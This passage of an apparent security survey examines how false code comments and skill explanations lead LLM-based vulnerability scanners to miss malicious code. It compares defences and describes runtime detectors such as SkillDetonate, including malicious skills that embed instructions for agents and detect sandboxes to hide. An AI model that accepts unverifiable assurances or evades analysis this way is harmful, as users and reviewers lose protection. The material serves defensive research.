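The first four rows below give the share of previously detected flaws that the attack hid. The last row gives the share of attack comments that got past the filter.

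| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter for unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The instructions helped only Vul-RAG. The other detectors often described the comment as untrusted but still accepted its claim. Separate analysis worked completely for VulnLLM-R but hardly at all for VulTrial, in which several copies of a model debate the code and can overturn the first analysis. Separate analysis therefore protects a verdict only if later steps can't overturn it because of the same comment.

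The filter's results look best, but they aren't directly comparable with those of the other three defences. Wu and Nita-Rotaru let their attacker adapt to those three, but tested the filter on comments developed against detectors without one. An attacker who knew about the filter might do better. The benchmark also contains only vulnerable functions, so it can't show whether filtering makes a detector flag non-vulnerable code more often.

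Other results on instructions are mixed. In Thornton's study, comments led to 14 missed flaws without a warning to distrust them and 4 with one. In the attack simulation by Shahriar and colleagues, a detailed warning reduced the share of hidden vulnerabilities from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the share rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed above 39% for every open model. A scanner's developer would have to test the instruction on the exact model the scanner uses.

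Liu and Gao tested an instruction that presented assurances as claims that still needed verification. It initially raised deepseek-chat's recall under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the increase was only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. They then added a separate call that checked every claim against the code and listed the refuted ones for the reviewer. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised recall under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the assurances were true. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not significant.

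### What the reviewer loses without the explanation

An honest author's comment often contains the only statement of what the odd code is for. Hiding every explanation from the reviewer in response to these results would make honest workarounds harder to understand and test, because the reviewer may not know which restriction to look for.

How much a reviewer loses when the explanation is removed varies from skill to skill. In the LibreOffice helper, the code tries to create a socket and uses the shim only if that fails, so a careful reviewer could work out the reason for the shim without the comment. A skill that changes the package registry gives no such clue. If its documentation says that the new server belongs to a particular company, someone can check with that company, but a reviewer who gets the skill after a filter has removed that statement sees only an unfamiliar address.

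The filter that Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested would probably remove the honest explanation in both cases. It deletes claims that a model can't verify from the visible code, which would include claims about the user's sandbox or employer. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for vulnerability detection, but for workarounds it removes the information that separates an honest case from an unexplained one.

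Hiding the explanation can also help an attacker. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) points out that a reviewer needs to know what a skill is meant to do to interpret suspicious code. For example, without the math-calculator skill's name and description, a reviewer would have found it harder to identify the skill as malicious from its outside connection.

There is some experimental evidence that removing assurances can make a reviewer miss more vulnerabilities. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, including true ones, the share of vulnerabilities deepseek-chat found was 10 percentage points lower than with the full set of true relevant notes. Refuted claims are also useful to a reviewer. In Liu and Gao's development tests, showing the reviewer which claims the code contradicted raised recall under false assurances by 13 points, while silently withholding those claims raised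 it by 6.

Thornton also advises against removing comments, on weak evidence. DeepSeek Chat detected 93% of flaws in code with misleading comments and 89% after Thornton removed the comments. Thornton attributes the drop to the loss of helpful context, but those comments were written to mislead. The model also detected 89% of flaws in code that never had comments, and Thornton found no significant difference between that rate and 93%.

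A compromise would be to split the review into two calls. The first would describe what the code does and rate it without seeing the comments. The second would list the explanation's claims and check those it could. Only a confirmed claim could lower the rating, and only if it accounted for everything the code does. Claims about the environment would stay unconfirmed until someone ran the skill to test them. This design combines the separate analysis from *ALIBI* with the claim checking from *Trusting the Tool*, but neither study tested the combination.

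### From vulnerabilities to malicious skills

The finding that applies best to skills is that models can change a security verdict because of text that doesn't change the code. This happened across many models, several programming languages and different kinds of text. In a direct example with a skill, Cisco's scanner and those used by skills.sh rated a malicious Trail of Bits test skill safe when it came with a false explanation about a corporate network. Nothing in the skill allowed the scanners to check that explanation.

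These experiments don't establish how much an explanation would change a skill scanner's verdicts. Trail of Bits didn't report testing a version of that skill without the explanation, so its test can't show how much the text contributed. The same is true of the LibreOffice helper. The vulnerability studies do include such comparisons, but their prompts, models and material differ from those of skill scanners. The 90% miss rate that *ALIBI* reports for missing pointer checks therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many malicious skills a scanner would miss.

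An AI reviewer may well be easier to persuade when judging intent than when looking for a flaw. If a comment falsely claims that a program performs a check, the reviewer can at least try to verify the claim against the code. But a skill can be malicious even if its comment is entirely true. Shahriar and colleagues found larger effects for flaws that had no obvious pattern, which suggests that verdicts requiring more judgement are easier to influence. Extending that to intent is a plausible guess.

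Researchers can remove comments from an ordinary program without changing what it does, because a compiler ignores them, but an agent also acts on the text it reads in SKILL.md. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes attacks that place malicious instructions in SKILL.md, or in comments and strings inside scripts, where they can look like normal documentation. Liu and colleagues found that the two dominant strategies among their 157 malicious skills were embedding instructions in documentation and stealing credentials through remote code.

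A scanner that deleted all this text before its review would miss such attacks, while the agent would still read them. A scanner would therefore have to inspect the text for harmful instructions without counting it as evidence that the skill is safe. Splitting these tasks between separate calls might help, but the filter in *ALIBI* didn't have to solve this problem.

Independent evidence about what the code does also seems to help AI reviewers judge skills. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compares a skill's declared behaviour with its actual behaviour and gives the differences to a language model along with the skill itself. On a collection of real-world skills, this system reached an F1 of 0.68 using Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.47 for the same model without that evidence. Part of the gain may come from a rule that can override the model's verdict that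 a skill is safe. The model also received the skill's own text, so the result doesn't show whether hiding explanations would have improved it further.

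## Evidence from running the skill

A tester can check an author's explanation for a workaround without first deciding whether to trust the author. They can run the skill in a controlled environment, record what it does, and compare the record with what they would expect if the explanation were true.

### Turning an explanation into predictions

Suppose an author says that a skill contains some odd code because certain environments block an operation. If that is true, four things should follow:

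1. The limit exists. Some environment in which people use the skill really does block the operation.
2. The workaround runs only when the limit is present.
3. The workaround does no more than the limit requires. It leaves alone any files, servers and settings that the skill wouldn't touch if the environment allowed the operation.
4. The task fails without the workaround, as long as the limit is in place.

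An attacker who cites a real limit in the skill's explanation can pass most of these checks, but the attack still has to do something a workaround for that limit doesn't require, such as reading a password. Looking for this extra behaviour is therefore the most useful part of the test. The other checks mainly show whether the explanation is accurate.

A skill written by an honest author can also fail some of these checks. The author may apply a workaround everywhere because that is simpler than testing for the limit, or leave it in after a software update makes it unnecessary. Even extra behaviour can be innocent, for instance if the skill collects usage statistics and the author forgot to mention it.

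An explanation must be specific to be testable. *SkillConsist* (2026), which describes a tool for finding contradictions within skills, offers a useful format that records each behaviour as a condition, an affected object, an effect and a location in the files. For the LibreOffice helper, the condition is that the operating system refuses to create an AF_UNIX socket, the object is the LibreOffice process, the effect is that four system functions are replaced, and the location is `soffice.py`. A comment that says only "needed for compatibility" gives neither a condition nor an effect, so a reviewer should give it no credit because no test result could contradict it.

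### A proposed test of the LibreOffice helper

The table below sets out a proposed test, not reported results. The tester needs two sandboxes, one that allows AF_UNIX sockets and one that refuses to create them but still allows `socketpair`, which the shim depends on. The tester also needs two copies of the script, one as Anthropic ships it and one edited to always start LibreOffice without the shim. Each of the four runs converts the same document, with fake login keys in the usual folders and a monitor recording files, processes and connections.

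The malicious version in the last column is an invented one, with the same comment but harmful code added to the shim.

| AF_UNIX sockets | Shim | Expected of an honest version | Expected of a malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Enabled | Converts the document without compiling or loading anything | May load the library anyway, to reach more machines; a careful one behaves like the honest version |
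| Allowed | Disabled | Converts the document | Also converts the document |
| Blocked | Enabled | Compiles and loads the library and converts the document | Does the same, but may also read the fake keys, contact an outside server or change a startup file |
| Blocked | Disabled | Fails to convert the document | Also fails if the limit is real; converts the document if the limit was only an excuse |

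The most informative comparison is between the run with sockets blocked and the shim enabled, and the run with sockets allowed and the shim disabled. If the helper is honest, the two should differ only in a compiler run, some temporary files, a loaded library and the calls the shim makes in place of the refused ones. The tester would have to explain any other difference.

The run with blocked sockets and no shim would show whether LibreOffice needs the socket. So far, the only evidence that it does is the helper's own code. If the conversion failed without the shim and worked with it, that would be evidence for the comment from outside the skill. If the conversion worked both times, the shim might be a pretext, but LibreOffice might also have changed since Anthropic wrote the shim.

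The helper's shim reports success even if the conversion failed, so the tester has to open the converted file and check it. Each run also needs an empty temporary directory, or the script could reuse a library left over from an earlier run.

Clean results in all four runs would not rule out the security hole, because none of the runs puts a foreign library in the temporary directory. A fifth run could put a harmless one there. If the script loaded it, that would confirm the vulnerability but would not be evidence of the author's intent.

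Malware researchers have for years compared runs in different environments to detect evasion. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, presented Disarm, a tool that looks for programs whose behaviour differs between analysis sandboxes. *BareCloud* (2014) describes the assumption behind such comparisons, that a difference in behaviour is evidence of an attempt to evade analysis. This assumption fails for the LibreOffice helper, which changes its behaviour by design when sockets are unavailable. With honest workarounds, the tester has to check whether the environment's limit explains the difference.

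### Earlier checks of descriptions against behaviour

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) used a program called CHABADA to compare 22,521 Android apps with their app store descriptions. CHABADA grouped the apps by the topics of their descriptions, listed the permission-protected functions that each app's code used, and picked out apps whose use of those functions was unusual for their group. One London restaurant guide stood out among travel apps because it retrieved the user's accounts and phone number, which it secretly sent to an advertising service.

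CHABADA flagged 56% of the malware in a test without having seen any malware before. But unusual apps are often harmless. The review *Android Security using NLP Techniques* (2021) mentions a later study in which most of the apps CHABADA tagged as malicious were false positives. *A First Look at Android Applications in Google Play related to Covid-19* (2020) applied the method to 78 apps, and some of the outliers stood out only for using the phone's vibration and media player functions.

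Newer programs such as *BERTDetect* (2025) use better language models to group the descriptions, but this is unlikely to help with honest workarounds, which will look unusual in any group.

Gorla and colleagues also note that the restaurant guide would not have been an outlier if it had been open about what it did, because CHABADA would have grouped it with advertising apps. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, which applies the same kind of comparison to skills, calls a skill's self-description an "insufficient trust anchor". *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) adds that contradictions among a skill's files don't necessarily cause harm when an agent runs it.

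### Creating the right conditions

CHABADA examined apps without running them. A runtime test can record what a skill does, but only if the sandbox contains whatever triggers the relevant code. For example, a skill that sorts files may do nothing wrong until it finds one with login details.

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, design each test around the skill. A language model first works out which tools and data the skill could affect. The system then writes a plausible user request and fills the sandbox with suitable files, fake credentials and stored memories. If the skill needs a service that isn't available, such as an email account, the system supplies an imitation that records how the skill tries to use it. When a run fails for technical reasons, another model tries to repair the setup and run it again, so that a crash doesn't count as good behaviour.

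In a test on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, the system caught 88% of the malicious ones and flagged 8% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 11. The best static scanner tested caught 70% and flagged 12%, a ratio of about 6. A version of that scanner with a language model caught 98% but also flagged 90% of the benign skills, a ratio of about 1.1, so a flag from it was almost no evidence that a skill was malicious.

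The same approach would suit the LibreOffice helper, but the system would have to identify a blocked socket as a condition worth creating. Lan and Xiao's examples are mostly things to add to the sandbox, like files and credentials, whereas honest workarounds often respond to something that is missing.

### Following sensitive data with SkillDetonate

Many honest skills read credentials and many connect to the internet, so a record that a skill did both is weak evidence of malice. The evidence is much stronger if the skill sent the credentials over the connection. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillDetonate, a runtime detector that tracks whether this happens.

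SkillDetonate runs the skill with an ordinary coding agent in a sandbox and watches the requests that programs make to the operating system. It has three main parts:

- It follows instructions that the skill produces while running. A skill can write new files, including instructions that weren't in the folder when the user installed it. Whenever a new instruction file appears in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate passes it to the agent to carry out in the same session.
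- It replaces secrets with markers. If the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate returns a unique label in place of the contents. If the label later turns up in the agent's text, it can only have come from that file. SkillDetonate also treats everything a program writes after reading a marked file as marked, so the trail survives even if the program compresses or encrypts the data.
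- It applies two rules to the record. Marked data must not reach an outside server that isn't on an approved list. And once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to approved folders and must not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

The final verdict depends only on these rules, not on the agent's opinion of the skill. A reassuring comment can't change how the rules are applied, but it can still influence what the agent does during the run.

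The researchers tested SkillDetonate on attacks from SkillJect, a benchmark of generated malicious skills, and on 622 malicious skills from the wild that they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. They also tested disguised versions of each skill that behaved the same way.

| Detector | SkillJect attacks caught | Benign skills flagged, including disguised versions | Wild attacks caught | Disguised wild attacks caught |
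|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 2.0% | 87.6% | 84% to 91% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 64.0% | 11.3% | 98.6% | About 10% |
| A coding agent asked whether the skill is malicious | 55.3% | 14.0% | 84.1% | 57% to 79% |

Averaged over the original and disguised versions, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the SkillJect attacks. Its main advantage is that its detection rate hardly changes when skills are disguised. On the undisguised wild skills, Cisco's scanner caught more and took 21 seconds per skill, compared with 153 for SkillDetonate.

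SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of undisguised wild skills, but that figure leaves out 81 of the 703 skills in the collection because their attacks wouldn't work in the sandbox. Counting those as misses would lower the rate to about 78%.

SkillDetonate has 96.7% recall and a 2% false positive rate, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of about 48. At the 0.16% base rate that Liu and colleagues found on two hubs, a flagged skill would have about a 7% chance of being malicious. That is better than the 2% for the best scanner in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, but most flagged skills would still be benign. The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, because the false positive rate is based on only three false positives among three versions each of 50 benign skills.

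Ji and colleagues then removed the data tracking, so SkillDetonate judged skills only on whether they did something sensitive. It still caught 95.8% of the attacks, but false positives rose from 2% to 16%, and the likelihood ratio fell from 48 to 6. Tracking the data had made the detector much better at clearing honest skills, which is good evidence for testing whether a workaround does more than it needs to. Without the part that follows new instructions, SkillDetonate caught only 30% of the attacks whose instructions appeared at runtime, down from 95.3%.

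SkillDetonate's rules still depend on someone's judgement about what is acceptable. For example, an honest skill that sends an access key to the small company that issued it would break the rule on outside servers unless someone had approved that company.

The LibreOffice helper could get either verdict from SkillDetonate, depending on whether the sandbox allows AF_UNIX sockets. If it does, the script never uses the shim, and the helper passes with the suspicious part untested. If it doesn't, the script writes a library to the temporary directory and loads it, which may break the rule on approved folders. A reviewer could infer little about the author's intent from either verdict.

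### Giving runtime evidence to an AI reviewer

A language model can take a skill's purpose into account, which fixed rules can't do. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November 2026, describes a system that collects static and runtime evidence and has a group of AI agents decide the verdict.

The static stage checks the skill's files against 58,674 rules, taken mostly from general malware detection. A match is a lead for later stages and is never enough for a verdict.

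In the dynamic stage, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. Its instructions are to perform only safe, local operations, and to skip anything dangerous but record what it skipped and why. The system then scores each suspicious pattern by its severity (40, 70 or 100) and by the quality of the evidence. For example, a pattern of medium severity scores:

- 70 × 1.00 = 70 if the monitor recorded it happening;
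- 70 × 0.70 = 49 if the skill's files contain the instruction but the agent didn't carry it out;
- 70 × 0.45 = 31.5, cut to a maximum of 25, if only the agent's commentary mentions it.

The total is:

dynamic score = min(100, highest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + bonus)

The bonus ranges from 0 to 15, depending on the number of independent pieces of evidence. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious at this stage. The numbers are rules of thumb, and the researchers didn't test how much the results depend on them.

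In the agentic stage, one model plans the investigation, several smaller ones examine individual findings, and another checks all the evidence against the skill's stated purpose. If they can't reach a verdict in three rounds, the case goes to a person, though this never happened in the test.

The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, with and without each kind of evidence. They ran existing scanners on the same skills.

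| System | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 1.9 |
| AI agents, with static evidence | 28 | 3 | 7.0 |
| AI agents, with runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 9.5 |
| AI agents, with both | 68 | 5 | 10.2 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 73 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with a language model | 68 | 40 | 1.3 |
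| YARA malware rules | 73 | 49 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 1.1 |

Runtime evidence made the largest difference, raising the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85. Adding static evidence raised it to 0.89, catching five more malicious skills with no new false positives.

With static evidence alone, the agents caught about half as many malicious skills as they did with only the skill's contents. They may have taken a lack of rule matches as a sign that a skill was safe, although most of the rules weren't written for skills.

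Cisco's scanner used a model with 8 billion parameters, while the new system used one with 122 billion for its final verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in false positives between the two therefore can't be attributed to the new system's design.

A similar problem affects the comparison between the system's own versions. The runtime evidence includes Claude Opus 4.8's account of what it refused to do and why, so adding it also gave the reviewers the opinion of another capable model that had read the skill. Some of the improvement may come from that opinion and not from running the skill. Testing a version in which Claude commented on the skill without running it would separate the two effects.

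This matters especially for stated explanations. If a comment persuades Claude that a dangerous step is legitimate, Claude may not list it among the steps it refused. The monitor would still record the step if Claude carried it out, but not if Claude chose to try something else.

The system also misjudged an honest skill called research-lookup, even with runtime evidence. The skill's instructions include a common installation command that downloads and runs a script, and its code sends an access key to the service it uses. The dynamic score was 27.5, below the threshold. The report lists the installation command as a benign setup step in one finding, with 100% confidence, and as remote code execution in another, with 92% confidence. The final verdict was malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

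### What a run can miss

Running a skill provides evidence only about the code that executes. Liu and colleagues ran each suspect skill three to five times with different inputs, but most of the unconfirmed candidates they later sampled contained triggers that had never fired. Ji and colleagues found that SkillDetonate missed attacks found in the wild mostly because the agent read the malicious instructions but didn't follow them. Other attacks did nothing because they depended on a server that no longer existed or an account that the sandbox didn't have.

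Repeating the test helps only with some triggers. If harmful code runs at random with probability p each time, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, ten runs would miss it 60% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take 59 runs. If the code runs only on a particular date or on a particular company's network, repeating the test in the same sandbox won't help.

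Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and hide its malicious behavior if it is. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that, for ordinary programs, detectors trained on sandbox recordings caught 63.2% of malware in other sandbox recordings but only 16.7% on users' own machines. Detectors trained on data from users' machines caught 49.5% there, which is still below the sandbox result. The researchers had already adjusted for differences in which programs appeared in each place, and they attribute the remaining gap to programs behaving differently.

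Skills make the problem worse, because a malicious skill can include instructions for the agent to work out whether it is in a test. Ji and colleagues suggest using more realistic sandboxes, varying the prompts, and developing an agent that carries out every instruction, even those that look dangerous. They accept that no runtime test is guaranteed to reveal everything.

A clean run should therefore lower the estimated odds that a skill is malicious, but only as far as the detector's miss rate justifies. With SkillDetonate's average detection rate of 87.3% on wild skills and its 2% false positive rate, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.127 / 0.98, or about 0.13, which cuts the odds to roughly an eighth of their previous value. For a malicious skill written to hide its behavior in SkillDetonate's sandbox, the ratio would be close to 1.

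It is better to report an incomplete test as incomplete. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) counts a suspicious finding as confirmed only if the run reached the code in question and the record supports the suspicion of harm. If the run never reached the code, or the agent refused to use the skill, the result is inconclusive. Lan and Xiao also use an "uncertain" verdict for incomplete records.

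The tools treat refusals differently, though. Lan and Xiao's system labels a skill malicious if the agent recognises and refuses a harmful action, while SkillDetonate has nothing to detect if the agent doesn't act. Counting refusals as evidence of malice will catch more attacks, but it could also flag honest workarounds. For example, an agent might well refuse to compile a library and load it into another program, even if the skill is harmless.

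### From effects to intent

Even a complete record of what a skill did may not show whether it was malicious. Liu and colleagues' reviewers didn't confirm malice in 605 of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously when run. Most of these were benign tools whose normal use involves sensitive operations, such as password managers and network security testing tools. To distinguish them from malicious skills, the reviewers had to compare each skill's behaviour with its documentation, so they still relied partly on the skill author's account.

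A runtime record is stronger evidence of intent when the behaviour has no plausible honest use. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a document converter to send the user's login keys to an unknown server, and a programming error is unlikely to collect keys and send them to a working address. But if a skill sends one key to an online service, a normal login and a theft look the same in the record unless the tester knows which service issued the key.

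The skill that changes the package registry is even harder to judge from a run. It would reveal the new server's address but not who controls it. An attacker could supply clean packages during the test and altered ones a month later, without changing anything in the skill.

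## Evidence from outside the skill: origin, declared permissions and curation

For the skill that changes the package registry, a company's IT department can say who controls the new server. Other evidence that the skill's author can't edit includes the original copy of the code, the identity behind a publisher's account, and the limits the user's own system sets.

### What hashes and signatures establish

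A reviewer can treat two files with the same SHA-256 hash (a widely used kind of fingerprint) as identical, because nobody knows how to make two different files that share one. A digital signature links a hash to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A skill's signature has to cover the whole folder, since the agent follows the text as well as running the scripts. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature file, `skill.oms.sig`, that covers everything else in the folder. Verification fails if someone has changed or added a file, though users can choose to ignore unsigned additions. NVIDIA warns that signing proves only that the released skill is the one the publisher signed, not that it is safe.

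A user also needs reason to believe that the key belongs to the publisher. Anyone can create a key pair, and the tool in ClawHub's *Skillsign* does so with one command. ClawHub rates the tool itself suspicious because of its sensitive capabilities. A signature from an unknown key shows only that the key's holder signed the files. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a signing system for ordinary software, addresses this by tying short-lived keys to people's existing identities and recording the signatures in a public log. Another system, in-toto, uses signed records of each production step to let users check that the files came from the expected process.

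Skill signing is still fairly new. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) listed a Sigstore-like protocol for skills as future work. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that developers adopt signing only if it fits easily into their normal work.

Some proposals overstate how much signatures protect users. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes turning skills into signed credentials. It claims that checking the issuer's signature prevents attacks like ClawHavoc, but an attacker with a publisher account can sign their own malicious skill. The check helps only if someone refuses to endorse that attacker, or if users reject publishers they don't know.

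Even a trustworthy signature applies to only one version of a skill. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends pinning, which means installing a specific version instead of the latest one, so that a compromised update doesn't reach every user automatically. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes a command that can show a link to the exact source commit (a fixed snapshot of the code), but only if ClawHub has traced the source itself and not if the publisher merely declared it. Pinning doesn't replace review. For example, OpenClaw can install a skill listed on skills.sh at an exact commit with the label "Not scanned by ClawHub".

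*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a stricter version of pinning, in which an agent loses its access as soon as the hash of its set of skills changes. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface, so the provider could change what the tool does without changing the hash. Pinning a skill that points to a remote package registry also doesn't pin the packages in that registry.

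### Comparing a re-uploaded skill with the original

ClawHub's "Docx" appears to be a copy of Anthropic's Word skill. In March, ClawHub warned that its owner was unknown and its licence proprietary. A reviewer could find out how closely it matches the original as follows:

1. Download one version of the copy, and Anthropic's skill from its public repository at a specific commit.
2. List the files in both folders and compute a SHA-256 hash for each.
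3. Set aside anything the hub added. ClawHub can put a generated file, `skill-card.md`, into an installed skill, which changes the fingerprint of the whole folder but not those of the other files.
4. If some of the remaining files differ, try earlier commits, since the copy may come from an older version.
5. Compare any file that still differs line by line.

| Result | What the reviewer can conclude |
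|---|---|
| Every file matches the current original | The copy is as safe as Anthropic's skill, with the same flaws |
| Every file matches an older commit | The same, but the copy lacks any later fixes |
| The known files match, but there is an extra one | The extra file needs review, and so does anything that might use it |
| One line differs | The changed version needs a fresh review |

If the match is complete, it doesn't matter much who uploaded that version, because Anthropic wrote the code. It will matter again at the next update, when the same stranger could change the code.

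This argument fails if even one line has changed, because the stranger may have written that line. The reviewer can't tell from the hash whether the change is a corrected typo or a back door, since any change produces a completely different hash. One new line of C in `soffice.py` would run inside LibreOffice with the user's privileges, and one new line in SKILL.md could send the agent to a different script. A line-by-line comparison shows the reviewer where to start, but they also have to read the unchanged code that interacts with the new line. Even if 99% of the skill is Anthropic's, the reviewer shouldn't trust it almost as much as the original, because an attacker would have good reason to hide a small change in a well-known skill.

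The licence is weaker evidence. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, every skill on ClawHub carries the permissive MIT-0 licence, and publishers can't override it. A proprietary licence file in the folder therefore suggests that the uploader had no right to publish the skill there, though plenty of honest developers are careless about licences. The hub's web importer accepts only public repositories that belong to the signed-in account and aren't forks (linked copies of someone else's repository). Uploading from a local folder is less strict, so an account's owner may not have written the skills published under it.

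### How far reputation should count

Knowing the publisher changes the prior odds that a skill is malicious. If the best scanner in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues blocks a stranger's skill, the odds that the skill is malicious are about 1 to 42. Suppose that one in 100,000 releases from an established company is malicious (an invented figure). The same block would raise the odds for one of the company's releases to only about 1 to 6,700, so it is reasonable to treat the same alarm differently depending on the publisher.

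The company's figure has to include the chance that someone else is publishing under its name, or that an insider is malicious. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. The person who planted it had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a maintainer. Trail of Bits cites the case as a classic supply-chain attack, in which the distributed package maliciously differs from the source code. A signature check wouldn't have caught the backdoor, because this person was entitled to sign releases. Anyone who judged the project by its history would also have trusted the release.

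A stolen account or signing key has much the same effect. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a compromised keyholder as the risk that remains in every system of signed software. Platforms can make this risk worse by exempting reputable publishers from checks. OpenClaw checks a community skill's trust status before downloading it, but skips this check for official ClawHub publishers. This saves effort on skills that are probably fine, but removes a safeguard from the accounts an attacker would most like to take over.

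Reputation is also easy to count twice, because language models can judge code more leniently when it is attributed to an expert. If a scanner gives its model the publisher's name, a reviewer who then adjusts the prior odds for that name counts it again. Hiding the name from the model would avoid this.

Knowing who published a skill is at least as useful after the skill turns out to be malicious as before. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found a ClawHub publisher who had put identical malicious payloads into most of their skills. One confirmed case should greatly raise the odds that the account's other skills are malicious too.

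None of this protects a user from honest mistakes in a skill's code. Anthropic's signature on the LibreOffice helper would confirm that the user had received Anthropic's code, but that code would still load an existing library from a predictable path.

### Declarations that someone enforces

Skill authors can declare what a skill needs, but a declaration limits the skill only if software enforces it. Willison called the Agent Skills specification "quite heavily under-specified", and according to the specification, support for `allowed-tools` may vary between agents. Some other systems are stricter, such as AlexClaw, a small agent project that denies a skill any permission it hasn't declared. For example, an AlexClaw skill that declares only web reading and calls to a language model can't write to the agent's memory.

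| Declaration | Who writes it | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `compatibility` | Skill author | The specification requires no check; it is free text of up to 500 characters |
| `allowed-tools` | Skill author | Claude Code skips permission prompts for the listed tools until the user's next message |
| `disallowed-tools` | Skill author | Claude Code removes the listed tools until the user's next message |
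| Deny rules | User or organisation | Claude Code blocks the tools for all skills |
| `requires.bins` and `requires.env` | Skill author | OpenClaw treats the skill as not ready if a listed program or variable is missing; ClawHub compares the list with the code |
| Permissions in AlexClaw | Skill author | The system denies everything not listed |

The `compatibility` field is also part of the skill's own explanation. The lists of required programs and variables are a little better as evidence, because ClawHub flags a skill whose code uses an undeclared access key. But OpenClaw only checks that the listed programs are installed, so a script can still run the compiler if the skill doesn't list it.

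Even real limits can be too coarse to stop a workaround. In Claude Code, deny rules apply to the agent's tool calls. If the user approves the command that starts `soffice.py`, the script can run a compiler and load a library without another prompt, so a rule against the agent calling the compiler wouldn't stop the script from running it. Only a sandbox could, because it also restricts the programs that a script starts. The limits also depend on the user's settings. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Anthropic says, Claude Code approves nearly every call that reaches the stage where it checks the mode.

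*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposes a mechanical proof that a skill's script stays within a signed list of capabilities. If every skill had to pass this check, a malicious insider would have to sign a list containing everything the attack needs, which would give investigators valuable evidence. This would work well against a calculator whose list includes network access, but much less well against the skill that changes the package registry, because the honest and malicious versions would declare the same capability.

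### How an honest author can make a workaround easier to verify

An author can start by disclosing the workaround where a user will see it before installation. For the LibreOffice helper, the header of SKILL.md might include this invented example:

```yaml
compatibility: >
  Requires LibreOffice. If the sandbox refuses AF_UNIX sockets,
  scripts/office/soffice.py compiles a shim with gcc and loads it
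  into LibreOffice with LD_PRELOAD.
metadata:
  openclaw:
    requires:
      bins: [soffice]
```

An attacker could copy this text, but it is specific enough to test, and it gives the user a chance to decline.

The compiler, gcc, appears only in the free text, but an honest author would have reason to leave it out of `requires.bins`, the field for programs. OpenClaw requires every program listed there to be present, so adding gcc would make the skill unavailable on machines that lack it, even those that don't need the shim. The format can mark environment variables as optional, but its list of fields has no equivalent for programs.

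Using a new private directory for each run would fix the security flaw and help reviewers, because the library could then come only from the skill's C code.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so the author could ship a compiled library and reviewers could verify it by comparing hashes. But the author would have to supply a library for each type of processor, and OpenClaw accepts only text-based files on ClawHub, which rules out a compiled library there. It would be simpler to move the C code from the Python script into its own file. A hash comparison could then show immediately whether a copy's shim had changed.

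The best solution is probably for the platform to provide the shim. The company that runs a sandbox knows what the sandbox blocks and could install one reviewed shim for every skill to use. Document skills would then need no unusual code, and reviewers wouldn't have to judge dozens of copies. Anthropic could do this for its own products, but an independent author who wants a skill to run elsewhere would still need a fallback.

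### When a hub flags an honest skill

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that ClawHub can lift a hold once it confirms a false positive, and that people who have lost access to their accounts can use an appeal form. If a scan labels a version malicious, its publisher can download the results, fix the skill and upload a new version. Another OpenClaw help page says that owners can request a rescan or, for some moderated content, submit an appeal explaining what changed or why the flag is wrong.

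Fixing the skill and uploading it again suits an honest author who has made a mistake. It is less suitable for a workaround that needs to do what the scanner reported. A rescan isn't much better, because LLM scanners can change their verdicts on identical files. Any publisher, honest or dishonest, can keep requesting rescans until one passes, and so get a better label without providing new evidence. An appeal helps only if the person deciding it checks the explanation.

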